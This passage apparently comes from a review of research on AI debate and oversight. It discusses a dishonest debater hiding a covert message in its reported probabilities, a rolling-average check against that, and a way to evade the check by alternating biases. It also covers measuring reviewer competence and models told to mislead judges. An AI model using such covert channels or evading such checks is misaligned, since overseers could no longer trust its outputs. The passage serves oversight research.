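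In doubly-efficient debate, a dishonest debater could send such a message through the probabilities it reports, raising each one slightly if Q is true and lowering each one slightly if Q is false. Holland and colleagues prove that changes below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, leave its chance of winning almost the same. The information the transcript carries about Q grows with the number of steps and with the square of the change. When K is 1, each change has to be smaller than 1/2,400, so revealing one yes-or-no fact would take on the order of millions of steps. That is slow, but a debater writing ordinary sentences has far more freedom in choosing its facts and wording.

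As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the debater's average error over the last W rounds. With W = 100, the opponent can catch a persistent bias about one-tenth the size of the smallest it could catch from a single round, though the judge has to do more work. A debater could probably avoid this check by alternating the direction of its changes in a pattern that the intended reader knows, so that the errors average out. They claim protection only against the strategy they studied.

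They were also motivated by how the framing of true evidence can influence people, but their theorems measure information and don't show that anybody would change their mind. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this. Some of their participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the change was not statistically significant. We still don't know how much a debate changes what people believe about other questions.

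### What a definition of human competence would have to state

A usable definition of competence would specify a task narrow enough to test, such as deciding within ten minutes whether two given passages of code conflict. It would also state separately how often the person misses a real conflict and how often they accept a false report of one. The results for Haiku show why an error rate measured on one task can't be assumed to hold for a harder one.

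The definition would also have to include how often errors occur together. Suppose two reviewers each miss 2% of real conflicts. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.04% of conflicts. If the second reviewer misses 30% of the conflicts that the first one missed, both will miss 0.6%, or 15 times as many.

Resistance to persuasion is harder to specify, because a person's error rate depends on who prepared the material. Let Π be a set of ways in which a model might present its case. The definition could then require that

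P(wrong verdict | task, π) ≤ ε for every π in Π.

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues requires Π to contain everything a model could say. An experiment can include only some of those strategies, so the definition has to state which ones, and developers would need to repeat the test when models learn new ones. Telling a model to mislead the reviewer may be too easy a test. When the researchers instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them, compared with 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. Honest mistakes probably occur more often on hard questions, where the reviewer is also more likely to be wrong.

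Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that could supply some of the missing figures. It would give everyone the same total time and randomly assign them to review a whole claim at once, make a series of smaller checks using fixed evidence, or make smaller checks and request evidence as they go. Records of each check would show whether people went wrong because they lacked evidence or misread it. Measuring shared errors as well would require several people to check the same items, and measuring resistance to persuasion would require training some of the models to mislead the checkers.
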